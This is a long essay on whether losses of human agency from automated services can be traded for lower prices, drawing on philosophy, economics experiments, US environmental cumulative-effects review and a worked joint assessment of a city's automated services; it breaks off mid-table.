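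The evidence for decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions makes the later ones worse, has held up no better. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, with the rate returning to about 65% after a break. Critics soon pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom succeed, tended to be heard last before the break. Decision fatigue is based on the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply. Two large replications tested this theory, in 23 laboratories in 2016 and 36 in 2021, and found effects close to zero. The tasks were short, so the results do not rule out that a long day of difficult decisions wears people down.

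Some people do want to make fewer decisions, and automation gives them relief. But they want that relief for particular decisions, and in the experiments they chose to delegate. Someone who pays to have a stranger pick a lottery for her has still decided who picks, so her choice is not evidence that she would be content if software ranked her job application without asking her.

### Why these prices do not settle the joint question

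In all these experiments, people put a price on one decision while keeping control of the rest of their lives. Freundt and colleagues note that if choice is like other goods, their method measures the value of one more choice, which may depend on how much choice a person has in everyday life. The earlier example of Teresa's ten savings of $70 assumes that it does. If that assumption is correct, premiums from people with plenty of control will understate how much the tenth loss of control matters to her.

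The two sides of the trade are also measured differently. The chatbot studies measure how much money people would demand to give up a chatbot, while the control experiments mostly measure what people sacrifice to keep control of a decision. People usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so comparing these two measures favours automation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that compensation is the right measure for goods that people already have. By that reasoning, it is also the right measure for control that people had before the software arrived.

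Compensation also wrongly counts dependence as a benefit. Suppose Teresa can write a good formal letter and would give up her chatbot for $5 a month. After three years of using it to write her letters, she can no longer write one alone and would want $20. Her measured surplus has quadrupled, although the chatbot does the same job and she has lost a skill. In the American surveys, the median valuation rose from $0.52 in December 2024, in a small sample, to $11.48 in March 2026. The tools improved greatly over that time, which may explain most of the rise, but the surveys cannot separate improvement from dependence. The same problem arises with Illich's car drivers, who would demand a lot of money to give up their cars in a city where nobody can walk to work.

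Tastes can adapt in the other direction too. The philosopher Jon Elster compared people who stop wanting what they cannot have to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes are sour. A young customer who has never reached a person at her energy supplier may be unwilling to pay for the chance, partly because she has never seen a person fix a mistake. Some adaptation is harmless. Hardly anyone today would pay to be able to shoe a horse, and it would be odd to call that a concealed loss. We cannot tell from a low price alone whether people have adapted harmlessly or lost something they would have valued.

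Finally, one person's price leaves out the effects on everyone else. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students who used TikTok would want an average of $59 to leave it for four weeks while their fellow students stayed. But the same students would have paid an average of $28 for everybody, themselves included, to leave. The app's value was therefore large and positive when measured one user at a time, but negative for the group as a whole. Much of this difference probably came from the fear of missing out, which matters less for a route-finder. Other people's choices could still matter for a staffed telephone line that survives only while enough people use it.

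Delegating to AI can also benefit other people. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips with help from AI. In one round an AI adviser suggested trades, in another the AI commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third an AI delegate could trade for the player. Participants most often preferred the adviser (44%) and least often the delegate (19%), yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' combined gains. Players who didn't use the delegate also gained, because other players' delegates made offers that were good for both sides. Here people's preference for control cost their partners money, and a price for control based only on that preference would leave out their partners' loss.

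The replaced worker's loss is also missing. *Creative destruction* (2026), a market experiment on competition between humans and AI, measures something similar. Participants who design computer games with an AI coding agent state what they would pay to do the job rather than skip it. Employers could ask call-centre staff a similar question, and the answers should be reported alongside the customers' savings.

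### Whether observed choices are still better evidence

An economist can accept all these defects and still prefer prices, because the alternative is often an observer's opinion. People who write about agency don't have to pay Teresa's bills, and they tend to have interesting jobs with a lot of discretion, so they may overrate how much others enjoy deciding things. More than a quarter of participants in the lottery experiment paid to avoid a choice, and an observer who made them choose would have left them worse off by their own standards.

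Asking people how they feel about control isn't an easy substitute either. Freundt and colleagues found that the premium was unrelated to any of five standard questionnaire measures, such as how much freedom people feel they have and how much they like to be in control. The questionnaires and the lotteries may measure different things, but a critic can't assume that people who say they value control in a survey would give anything up for it.

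This is a good argument for relying on people's choices, but it doesn't show that we should rely on their choice of a single app while all the alternatives still exist. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked people to choose, but between two states of the world that they would share with others. Kahn's test of the Ithaca railway has the same form, since it depends on what each resident would have pledged to keep the trains. In both cases the evidence still comes from the people affected, and the observer decides only which question to ask.

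Teresa's council could put such a question to its residents. For a year, some districts could keep staffed counters and telephone lines for €2 per household per month, while others go without both and save the money. The districts could then swap for a second year before everyone votes on which arrangement to keep. People who have lived with both would know more about what they were giving up than customers who have seen only one. A vote would also give Teresa's preference the same weight as her richer neighbour's, whereas what each would pay depends partly on what they can afford. If most residents still chose to save the €2, that would be much stronger evidence against the critics of automation than any number of individual downloads.

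## Whether agency can be traded for lower prices

Suppose the residents have tried both arrangements, and most of them vote to close the staffed counters and save €2 a month. A claimant who relied on the counter could accept that the vote was fair and still object that the council should not have offered to trade the counter for savings. Whether she is right depends on what kind of good agency is, and there are three main positions. On the *trading view*, agency is one good among others, and people should give some of it up whenever they gain more than they lose. On the *separate-scales view*, agency and commodities have different kinds of value, so a loss of agency can't be measured in money. On the *floor view*, people may trade agency for savings as long as they keep a minimum amount of agency.

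### The trading view

Cost-benefit analysis applies the trading view. An analyst gives every effect of a proposal a money value, usually what the people affected would pay to have it or accept to put up with it, and recommends the proposal if the gains exceed the losses. The analysis is *welfarist*, meaning it counts only how well people's lives go. The control premiums that economists measure in experiments would count as one more cost.

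People often give up control in exchange for other things. A tourist on a package holiday lets the tour operator choose her hotel, and she would not think she had given up something priceless.

Refusing to put a price on agency can also mean preserving less of it. Suppose a council spends €60,000 a year on a counter with 300 visitors and closes another that cost €20,000 and had 1,000. The counter it kept costs €200 per visitor, while the one it closed cost €20. By keeping the busier counter instead, it could have served 700 more people and saved €40,000. So even someone who cares only about agency has to compare costs. But this argument only shows how to spend a budget for agency well, not that the council may close both counters to cut taxes.

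### Reasons to value agency in itself

Sen's distinction between agency and well-being suggests that agency is more than a means to comfort, so people can lose something even when a machine makes them equally comfortable without it. *Development as Freedom* (2000) adds a thought experiment in which a dictator decides where everyone works and what everyone buys, and people end up with exactly the jobs, incomes and goods they would have chosen. Sen thinks they would still have good reason to prefer choosing for themselves.

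Sen also cites historical evidence from the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. After the abolition of slavery in the American South, planters tried to keep their work gangs together by offering wages worth more than double what the workers had received as slaves, but the attempts generally failed. The refusals show that very poor people gave up a lot of income to escape a master, though they don't isolate the value of choice, because gang labour was exhausting as well as unfree. Teresa's situation is only loosely comparable, since her shopping app has little of a master's power over her, though the benefits office has more.

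In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank and believe it is all real. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them. Automation is closer to his less famous *result machine*, which produces in the world whatever result a person would have produced herself. A washing machine, for example, really does clean the clothes. Nozick found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us".

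Critics reply that people may refuse the experience machine only because they prefer the life they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real lives, 50% when they were in reality millionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when they were in reality in a maximum-security prison. When Dan Weijers asked people about Nozick's original machine, 84% refused to plug in. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard suggests that risk aversion may also play a part.

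Weijers also asked 82 people to advise a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and been much happier there, and 54.5% recommended the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people recommended reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. This criticism is fair, but Rowland had asked participants to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

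Together, the surveys suggest that people value contact with reality for its own sake, but that many would give it up for enough happiness. The trading view would predict this, because people can value something in itself and still trade it, as they do when they leave a good party to get some sleep. The surveys concern reality rather than control, so a survey about the result machine would be more relevant to automation.

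### Effort, convenience and a life with less work

In *The Moral Complexion of Consumption* (2000), Albert Borgmann gives a reason to care about everyday effort. A *device*, such as central heating, supplies a commodity, such as warmth, and hides how it does so. A *focal practice*, such as cooking for friends or playing an instrument, takes skill and attention, and much of its value lies in doing it. Comparing a home-cooked dinner with a microwaved one only by taste, price and preparation time leaves out the evening's value to the cook and her guests.

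Borgmann can sound nostalgic about hard work. He says cities could have kept some of the effort of fetching water by installing four public taps on each block, but concedes that this would have taken a lot of time. He also notes in passing that a family had no dinner unless one of its women cooked it. For many of those women, cooking was a duty. People may value the effort in a focal practice because they have chosen it, and a person who can order a takeaway is freer to enjoy cooking than one who can't.

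But Borgmann thinks going back completely is neither possible nor desirable, and he welcomes ease in health, transport and utilities. He asks people to keep a central place in their lives for focal practices, which is advice about a whole life rather than any one device. It applies best to the things Teresa does for herself. Filling in a benefits form is not a focal practice, so she loses nothing of this kind when software does it for her.

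The philosopher John Danaher is much more favourable to automation. *Automation and Utopia* (2019) argues that paid work is bad for many people, because employers have too much power over them, contracts are insecure and work takes over their free time. Danaher welcomes the automation of jobs, but worries that automation in the rest of life could make people passive. His remedy is a life built around games, crafts and virtual worlds, where people pursue goals they don't need to reach. Chess shows that this can work, since people have kept playing it long after computers became unbeatable.

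Such a life could give people goals of their own and plenty of skill. It would do less to give them a say in shared decisions, and a chess player would still need an income that somebody else could cut off. Sen adds that unemployment benefits do not make up for everything the unemployed lose, including skills, self-confidence and health. But those people lived among others who had jobs. If hardly anyone worked, people might no longer feel ashamed of not working, though workers would also lose their bargaining power.

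Danaher's argument also supports a more general objection, that overriding people's wish for convenience reduces their agency, because people who want less effort have ends of their own. Sen holds that something is lost whenever a society stops people from making an exchange, even if it has good enough reasons. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) similarly argues, about taxes meant to discourage drinking, that every price rise is a prohibition for those who cannot afford the new price. A tax on automated services to protect human agency would likewise force Teresa to do without them, while her richer neighbour could pay the tax and keep using them.

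This objection is strongest against bans and taxes. It is weaker against a rule requiring the council to keep a staffed counter, because Teresa can still use the app. The rule costs taxpayers money, but it doesn't override anybody's wish for convenience.

### The separate-scales view

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) defines two options as *incommensurable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One test is to improve one option slightly. For example, a council can afford either a staffed counter or a playground, and neither seems better. It then finds the money to open the counter for one more hour a week. If the two options had been equally good, the extra hour would make the counter better. If the counter still doesn't seem better, they weren't equally good. But the test can't rule out that one option is better and the council is unsure which.

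Raz also argued that part of valuing some things is refusing to compare them with money. A person who would consider accepting a fee to leave her husband for a month, and only wants to know how much, doesn't understand marriage as most people do. One possible reply is that someone who finds the offer insulting has compared her marriage with the money and thinks the marriage is worth far more. Another is that couples do spend months apart for the sake of a well-paid job, so perhaps the insult lies in what the payment is for.

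Elizabeth Anderson (1993), in *Value in Ethics and Economics*, rejects cost-benefit analysis on related grounds. On her account, people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They value a kettle for its use and will replace it with another that works as well, but they owe other people respect however useful those people are. An analyst who asks what claimants would pay for a hearing treats the hearing like the kettle, as something valued for its use. Anderson would rather settle such matters by democratic discussion, in which citizens have to give each other reasons, than by adding up what each would pay as a consumer.

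The separate-scales view protects agency less than its defenders might hope. If a staffed counter and a playground are incommensurable, the council does nothing wrong by choosing the playground. A series of such choices can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose the council replaces a counter that opens five days a week with a playground, and later replaces the playground with a counter that opens four days a week. Neither exchange was for the worse, yet the residents now have a worse counter than they started with. As with Quinn's self-torturer, one can see the loss only by comparing the end of the series with the beginning.

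The view also gives little guidance about amounts. Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, describes two ways analysts can respond when costs and benefits are incommensurable. They can report several measures side by side or keep the conventional single measure despite its faults. With several measures, a council could at least see how many people lose a hearing as well as how much money it saves, but somebody would still have to decide how many hearings to give up.

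### The floor view

A floor is a minimum of human choice or participation that may not be traded away for any saving. An extreme case is Mill's view that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because freedom cannot include being "free not to be free". Mill normally opposed interfering with a person's voluntary acts, because her choice is evidence that what she chooses is at least bearable to her, and because her liberty matters. Neither reason applies when she sells herself into slavery. She gives up all later use of her liberty, and once she is a slave, the fact that she stays is no evidence that she wants to.

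The point about evidence also applies to Illich's car drivers. We learn little from their continued driving if they can no longer get around on foot. Mill accepted that his reasons apply well beyond slavery, but he thought the necessities of life constantly require people to accept some limits on their freedom. He also thought people should be able to withdraw from almost any agreement that isn't about money. This suggests setting the floor at the point where people would lose the ability to change their minds, since above it they can usually correct a bad trade.

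Several small losses can together take a person's agency below a floor. Suppose Teresa starts with 100 points of agency, the floor is 40, and each of her ten automated systems takes 8 points. Ten assessors who each compare one system with full control would approve them all, because each would see a fall only from 100 to 92. But the eighth system takes her from 44 points to 36. Enforcing a floor requires knowing how much agency she has left, so the floor view is a form of joint assessment.

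Deciding where to set the floor is the hardest part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar use of *basic capabilities*, as a cut-off for identifying poverty rather than a way to rank everyone's standard of living. One candidate for the floor is Raz's condition that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, but it may be too demanding. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that the conditions for adequacy are more demanding than people commonly suppose, and that there is no plausible case for giving everyone an adequate range. He also sees a tension between supporting autonomy and welcoming rapid economic and technological change. A workable floor would probably have to be lower, and might cover only the power to contest important decisions and to leave services people use by choice.

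A floor also makes a single point matter a great deal. Teresa may sell a point for €5 if she has 41, but not for €5 million if she has 40. Defenders can soften this by sometimes allowing people to fall below the floor for the sake of other basic interests, such as survival, but never for lower prices. Without that qualification, the floor view would give the wrong answer in some cases where lives are at stake.

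### Four cases

The table sets out what each view would most plausibly recommend in four cases.

| Case | Trading view | Separate-scales view | Floor view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons replace lift operators | Accept if passengers and owners gain more than operators lose | Accept, but don't treat the operators merely as a cost | Accept if the operators can still make a living |
| A ban on human driving saves lives | Accept if the lives saved are worth more than the lost control | Let citizens decide after discussion | Accept if people still choose where and when they travel |
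| An automated benefits office is cheaper and more accurate | Accept if the gains exceed what claimants lose | Reject if claimants lose their hearing | Accept only if a person can overturn decisions |
| A poor household can have an automated doctor or none | Accept | Accept, without treating it as equal to human care | Accept as an improvement for people below the floor |

*Lift operators.* According to the economist James Bessen, lift operator was the only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census that automation had largely eliminated by 2010. Passengers lost almost no control, since they still choose their floor, and they no longer depend on an operator being on duty. The operators lost their jobs and the bargaining power they had shown in September 1945, when a strike by New York's lift operators and other building staff kept huge numbers of office workers from their desks. All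 three views can accept the change if the operators found other work, so not every transfer of a task to a machine is a serious loss of agency.

Suppose a ban on human driving would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in a country with 10 million drivers. If the government values preventing a death at €5 million, the benefit is €5 billion a year, or €500 per driver. On the trading view, the ban is worthwhile if drivers would on average accept less than €500 a year to give up driving, leaving other costs aside. The separate-scales view matters less here because the gain is fewer deaths rather than cheaper goods, and people who die in crashes lose all their agency. Many of them were not driving, so the ban also protects other people and isn't paternalism in Mill's sense.

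On the floor view, much depends on who controls the cars. A passenger who can still go anywhere loses the skill and pleasure of driving, though she could keep both by driving on a private track. If the government or the manufacturer can stop cars from going to a demonstration, she also loses the freedom to go where she chooses, which is much more important, and safety doesn't require giving anyone that power.

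Suppose a benefits office has 2,000 claimants, each with one claim a year. Officers get 160 claims wrong (8%), while software gets 100 wrong (5%) and saves €400,000. But if claimants used to get half of the officers' mistakes corrected at the counter, only 80 remained. Without the counter, all 100 of the software's mistakes remain, so the more accurate system leaves more mistakes uncorrected. If the office spends €100,000 of its savings on staff who hear appeals, and they also correct half the mistakes, 50 remain and taxpayers still save €300,000.

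If the software is so accurate that appeals would correct hardly anything, there is little reason on the trading view to keep the appeals staff. Sen would still object, because denying someone due process can violate their rights whatever outcome a fair procedure would have reached. Some claimants might disagree and prefer the software, especially if officers used to humiliate them. A good compromise is to let claimants choose between software and a person. On the floor view, they need at least a person to appeal to, because they live on this money and cannot take their claim elsewhere.

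*The automated doctor.* A family with no access to a human doctor gains a great deal from a competent automated one. In the 1985 lectures *The Standard of Living*, Sen argues that commodities matter for what people can do and be with them, and a sick person can do very little. A regulator who prohibited the service because it lacked a human doctor would push the family further below any reasonable floor. A sensible floor must therefore allow changes that help people already below it. Nozick similarly set aside dire alternatives, such as a life of torture, when asking whether to plug into the experience machine.

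Sometimes a family has to choose between an automated doctor and no doctor only because of a government decision. If the government could afford a clinic but cancels it because the automated doctor exists, the automated doctor should be compared with the clinic. The family may then be offered an automated teacher for its children and an automated court for its disputes, each better than nothing. Its members would end up healthier and better educated, but they might have nobody to turn to when one of these systems fails them. They should accept each offer, but a government that could afford more should not treat their acceptance as proof that they have enough.

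### Who saves and who loses control

The trading view, as described so far, adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Many cost-benefit analysts approve a change if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid. In the benefits office without appeals staff, 50,000 taxpayers each save €8 a year, or €400,000 in total. If the 2,000 claimants would each pay €50 to keep a hearing, their combined loss is €100,000, so the change passes this test.

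It may fail once the analyst adjusts for income. If the claimants have a fifth of the taxpayers' income, and an extra euro is worth five times as much to them, their loss counts as €500,000. This correction is consistent with the trading view, so defenders of that view have no reason to ignore it.

Actual compensation would address part of the complaint. Taxpayers could pay each claimant €50, for a total of €100,000, which is also the cost of the appeals staff. The two remedies are about equally good on the trading view, but the appeals staff are better on the other views because €50 does not give a claimant anyone to hear her case. Cash is a better remedy for the lift operators, who mainly lost income, although it won't restore their bargaining power.

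Another approach draws on T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and compares individual complaints instead of totals. Keeping the appeals staff means each taxpayer saves €6 instead of €8. A taxpayer who loses €2 has a much weaker complaint than a claimant who can't contest a mistake about her rent, however many taxpayers there are. But small costs also accumulate. If taxpayers gave up €2 a year for each of 100 services, each would lose €200 a year, and a low-paid worker might reasonably complain about that.

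The overall effect on fairness depends on whether the same people lose each time. For example, ten services might automate in the same way, so that for each service 2,000 users lose €50 each and all 50,000 residents save €8 each. If every service has different users, 20,000 people lose €50 once but save €80 in total, so each comes out €30 ahead. If the same 2,000 people use all ten services, each loses €500 and saves €80, ending up €420 worse off. The total gain is €3 million in both cases, and the ten separate reports would also be the same.

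Teresa is more likely to be in the second situation, because people with low incomes depend on more services that make decisions about them. A vote would not necessarily protect her. Sen argues that the people affected by economic change should take part in deciding what to give up for it, but in this example 48,000 residents gain and 2,000 lose. If the majority votes for its own savings, the minority will lose every vote unless some things cannot be traded for lower prices.

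## How a joint assessment could be carried out

Separate reports on ten automated services cannot show whether the same residents lose out from all of them, so somebody has to study the services together. American environmental agencies spent decades trying to assess the combined effects of dams, roads and pipelines. Competition authorities have done this for company mergers, courts for police surveillance, and Amish congregations for telephones and cars.

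### Cumulative effects assessment

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of many projects before approving them. From 1978, regulations also required them to consider cumulative effects, meaning the project's effects added to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook without legal force, suggests that the worst damage may come from many minor actions combined. It notes that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta.

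The handbook sets out eleven steps. The main ones are easiest to follow with an example, such as a regulator deciding whether to license a tenth dam on a salmon river.

Analysts start a cumulative assessment by choosing a resource, such as salmon, and then work out what is already harming it and how much more harm it can take. In an ordinary assessment, they would start from a project, such as a dam, and predict its effects. The handbook advises analysts to "count what counts" and leave out effects that could not change the decision.

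*Setting the boundaries and the baseline.* The study should cover the whole river basin, because fish move across county lines. Its boundaries should be wide enough to include the important effects but narrow enough to keep the work manageable. The regulator also needs to know what the river was like before the first dam, because a study that uses the river with nine dams as its baseline will leave out most of the damage.

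A joint assessment would list the other projects, including the nine dams, any that are planned, and the farms and factories that draw off or warm the water.

The regulator estimates the combined effect of all the dams. If each dam lets 90% of the fish past, nine dams let through about 39% and ten let through about 35%. The regulator then compares this estimate with a threshold, such as the smallest number of fish that can sustain the population. If nobody knows the threshold, the handbook recommends using national, regional or community goals instead.

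*Attribute shares.* A regulator who wants the dams' owners to pay for repairs must also divide the blame among them. Of every 100 fish that set out, the first dam stopped ten, but the tenth would stop only about four, because so few are left. An equal split of the 65 lost fish would assign 6.5 to each dam. The regulator can't decide by arithmetic which method is fairer. Updating the baseline also makes each new dam look less harmful than the last, even as the salmon approach collapse, so the regulator needs the threshold as well.

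Agencies often did this work badly. The handbook cites a study by McCold and Holman of 89 environmental assessments, the short kind of NEPA review, from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. Agencies were preparing about 45,000 of these short reviews a year, compared with about 450 full impact statements. The study predates the handbook, so it doesn't show whether the handbook helped. NEPA is also limited because it requires agencies to study environmental harm but not to avoid it.

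### Why American agencies are giving it up

The Supreme Court narrowed NEPA in May 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had ruled that the federal railway board should have studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway would make possible. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). They held that agencies need not study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, particularly those outside their authority, and that courts should defer to agencies on which effects to study. Justice Kavanaugh complained in his opinion that court-imposed reviews had made projects more expensive and stopped some from starting, SCOTUSblog reported.

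The ruling allows agencies to study more than the minimum, but the federal government was already withdrawing the regulations that had required cumulative analysis. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations in February 2025 and confirmed this in January 2026 (*CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*). The Interior Department dropped its own requirement in February 2026 (Sabin Center at Columbia University, *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*). In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose dam licences had been one of the handbook's main examples, said it would stop doing cumulative analyses. Its chair called them a waste of time and money (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*).

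On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permits in decades, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law*. In an October memo on the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, Bookbinder (2026) expected it to exempt more projects from NEPA and make the remaining reviews almost unenforceable, but accepted that it would also make renewable energy projects easier to approve. Delay is a serious objection to environmental reviews, because they can hold up wind farms as well as pipelines.

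The Supreme Court's reasoning relies partly on other agencies reviewing the other projects. Kranz and Perls point out that the Court gave no evidence for this and did not consider that more projects may become exempt. Even if every project had its own review, each reviewer could still wrongly assume, as Teresa's ten assessors did, that nothing else had changed. The argument about authority is stronger, since a railway board can't regulate oil wells, but what others do can still affect an agency's own decision. For example, a regulator licensing a tenth dam needs to know about the first nine, even if it has no power over them.

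The American retreat suggests that a joint assessment of automation will not last long if it is slow, has no clear limits and gives opponents many grounds to sue. It doesn't show that cumulative effects are unimportant.

### Mergers, police tracking and the Amish

A company that buys one small rival at a time may never make a purchase large enough to worry a competition authority. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines therefore allow them to examine a whole series of acquisitions. That year the Federal Trade Commission sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, alleging that it had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas and then raised prices. In 2024 a judge allowed the case against the company to proceed. Such a review works because a single buyer is responsible for the whole series. Teresa's ten systems have no such buyer, although a council that automates several of its own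 services is in a position similar to the buyer's.

American privacy law contains a comparable idea, called *mosaic* reasoning. Anyone may see a car on a public street, but a record of all its journeys for a month can reveal its driver's religion, illnesses and love affairs. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that police had carried out a search by tracking a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks, because the full record revealed far more than the individual journeys did. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), when it required police to get a warrant before obtaining seven or more days of a phone's location records. It left open whether a shorter period would also need one. Courts can recognise a joint effect without knowing exactly where it begins, but police then have to guess how much tracking they can do without a warrant.

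The Amish decide together which technologies their members may use. In the early twentieth century, many congregations banned telephones from the home but later let several families share one in a shed. Most forbid members to own cars but let them pay a driver. A telephone saves time, but the congregation also considers how visiting and mutual help would change if every family had one. Members usually reaffirm the rules twice a year, when they can reconsider earlier decisions.

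Amish congregations are small, however, and share a faith. They may shun baptised members who defy the rules, and their children normally leave school at about 14, which makes it harder to live elsewhere. Members keep a say in how their community lives but have fewer options as individuals. A city could review technologies regularly, as the Amish do, and set conditions on their use instead of simply accepting or banning them. It could do this without penalties such as shunning.

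### Šucha's proposal for AI

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for applying environmental methods to AI. Smuha had already looked to environmental law for remedies, but Šucha also proposes what to measure. The paper covers systems that the EU's AI Act treats as low-risk, such as news feeds and chatbots. It takes lead as its model, because regulators once considered low levels of lead safe for children.

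Šucha describes a person's cumulative exposure to AI along five dimensions:

- *Frequency* is how often she deals with AI systems.
- *Duration* is how long each episode lasts, and how long her exposure lasts over her lifetime.
- *Intensity* is how actively the systems shape her thinking, for example by personalising what she sees.
- *Diversity* is how many different systems she uses during the same period.
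- *Developmental timing* is her stage of life.

Teresa's son may use fewer systems than she does but be more vulnerable, because he is twelve. Šucha gives no formula for combining the dimensions, so it isn't clear which of the two is more exposed overall. The dimensions' effects might simply add up, reinforce one another or appear only past a threshold, and Šucha wants researchers to test which.

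Existing AI audits examine one system at a time. Šucha would require developers to map the other AI systems their users deal with, forecast how use will change over the years, and assess whether their own product might push a population past a critical level. Developers would have to update these assessments regularly. But the developer of Teresa's evening companion knows little about her news feed and has a commercial reason to find no problem. A public body would probably have to collect and combine the information.

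The plan also needs measures of whole populations, and Šucha proposes five.

| Capacity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Sustained attention | A standard attention task |
| Control of one's emotions | An established questionnaire |
| Quality of social connections | Questions in surveys such as the European Social Survey |
| Independent decision-making | Experimental tasks and questions about reliance on algorithms |
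| Coherent identity | An established "sense of coherence" questionnaire |

Researchers could add these to health surveys and the international PISA school tests, which would save money and produce results over many years.

The work would proceed in overlapping phases. In years 1 to 3, researchers would measure groups with different amounts of exposure and test whether exposure predicts differences in the five capacities after controlling for demographic factors. Developers would try out cumulative assessments in years 2 to 4, and national and international surveys would adopt the measures that work in years 3 to 5. A general review would follow. Šucha accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens if the first phase finds no significant association.

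Šucha also says what would count against each suspected harm. The idea that delegation makes people worse at deciding in general would lose support if heavy delegators still decided well in areas they had not delegated. The first phase would be a weaker test of this than the randomised trial of nine areas, because it only compares people who already differ. Finding no association would also prove little if the pilot groups were small.

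Šucha suggests simulating populations by computer, because people may not want to wait decades for results. This could help researchers compare hypotheses, but a simulation built on the assumption that feeds reduce attention can't test whether they do. Šucha acknowledges that the simulations need checking against real outcomes. Šucha also proposes putting a money value on capacities such as attention, and guesses, without calculating it, that they are worth several per cent of the world's GDP.

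*The silent accumulation* is a theoretical paper, and much of the research it cites finds only correlations, often small ones. Šucha also recognises that the comparison with pollution is imperfect, because people consciously choose and shape technology. Exposure to lead has no benefit, but a pupil can spend the same amount of time with AI learning algebra or having it do her homework. A high exposure score therefore does not measure harm, and a regulator who simply tried to reduce exposure would also take away translation software and good tutors.

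Most of Šucha's five measures concern what happens in people's minds. They could miss the harm to someone who has excellent attention and judgement but is rejected by every employer's software. A joint assessment of people subject to automated decisions needs other measures.

### A joint assessment for one city

Suppose four kinds of service are being automated in a city of 100,000 adults. Energy and water suppliers replaced their telephone staff with chatbots in 2021. The largest employers began screening applicants with software in 2023, and in 2024 the clinics began using software to decide who sees a doctor. The council plans to automate its benefits office in 2027.

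The assessors first decide what to protect. They choose people's ability to get a serious mistake corrected, and they define a serious mistake as one that makes someone lose a week's income, a job interview or medical care they need. They measure how many such mistakes remain uncorrected each year. This measure leaves out much of agency, including skill, but they can count these mistakes in all four services.

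The study covers everyone who lives in the city, and its baseline is 2020, before the first automated system came into use. Independent reviewers re-examine random samples of old and new decisions. They apply the same test to the human staff of 2020, who also made mistakes that nobody corrected. The table shows invented results, with forecasts for the benefits office.

| Service | Yearly saving | Uncorrected mistakes a year, 2020 | Uncorrected mistakes a year, automated |
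|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | €0.6 million | 100 | 400 |
| Hiring | €1.5 million | 350 | 250 |
| Clinics | €3.0 million | 200 | 600 |
| Benefits | €2.0 million | 50 | 350 |
| Total | €7.1 million | 700 | 1,600 |

Hiring has improved, so a rule against all automation would have made that service worse. In its own report, the benefits office had forecast only 150 uncorrected mistakes. It assumed that sick claimants could prove their illness with a doctor's letter, but the clinics' software now sends many of them home without seeing a doctor. This adds 200 mistakes that appear in neither report, because each report covers only its own service.

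The assessors also have to include software that residents use themselves. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm public offices by letting people produce plausible appeals and complaints with almost no effort. If the benefits office can hear 1,000 appeals a year and receives 3,000, even well-founded ones may go unheard. The office could sort them with AI, but then that software would help decide which of the office's mistakes get corrected. The office's forecast should therefore allow for more appeals than it receives now.

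Next, the assessors survey the same residents about all four services. Suppose the 1,600 mistakes affect 900 people, and 150 of them experience a mistake in every service. If mistakes were spread at random, almost nobody would experience one in all four. These 150 people are one-sixth of those affected but experience 600 of the mistakes. The council might set a second limit, on how much may go wrong for any one person, and give these residents a caseworker who can deal with all four services.

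Gains should also be assessed jointly. Suppose the clinics and the benefits office share a reception desk that costs €0.4 million a year, and each report claims the whole amount as its own saving. The true total is then €6.7 million. Savings can also depend on each other, because neither service can close the desk while the other still uses it. The assessors should also include gains that don't appear as savings, such as medical advice at night for people who previously had none.

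### When the total is too high

The council still has to decide how many uncorrected mistakes are too many. This limit is a political choice, because there may be no natural threshold like the smallest number of salmon that can sustain a population. The same would be true of the minimum human presence that Moon and Boudreaux recommend in important decisions. Suppose the council consults residents, including claimants and patients, and sets the limit at 1,400 mistakes a year. The four separate reports add up to 1,400, which would be acceptable, but the total in the joint assessment is 1,600.

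The table compares four ways to meet the limit. For simplicity, it uses the savings in the original reports and ignores the shared desk.

| Response | Yearly savings lost | Uncorrected mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the latest system (benefits) | €2.0 million | 1,300 |
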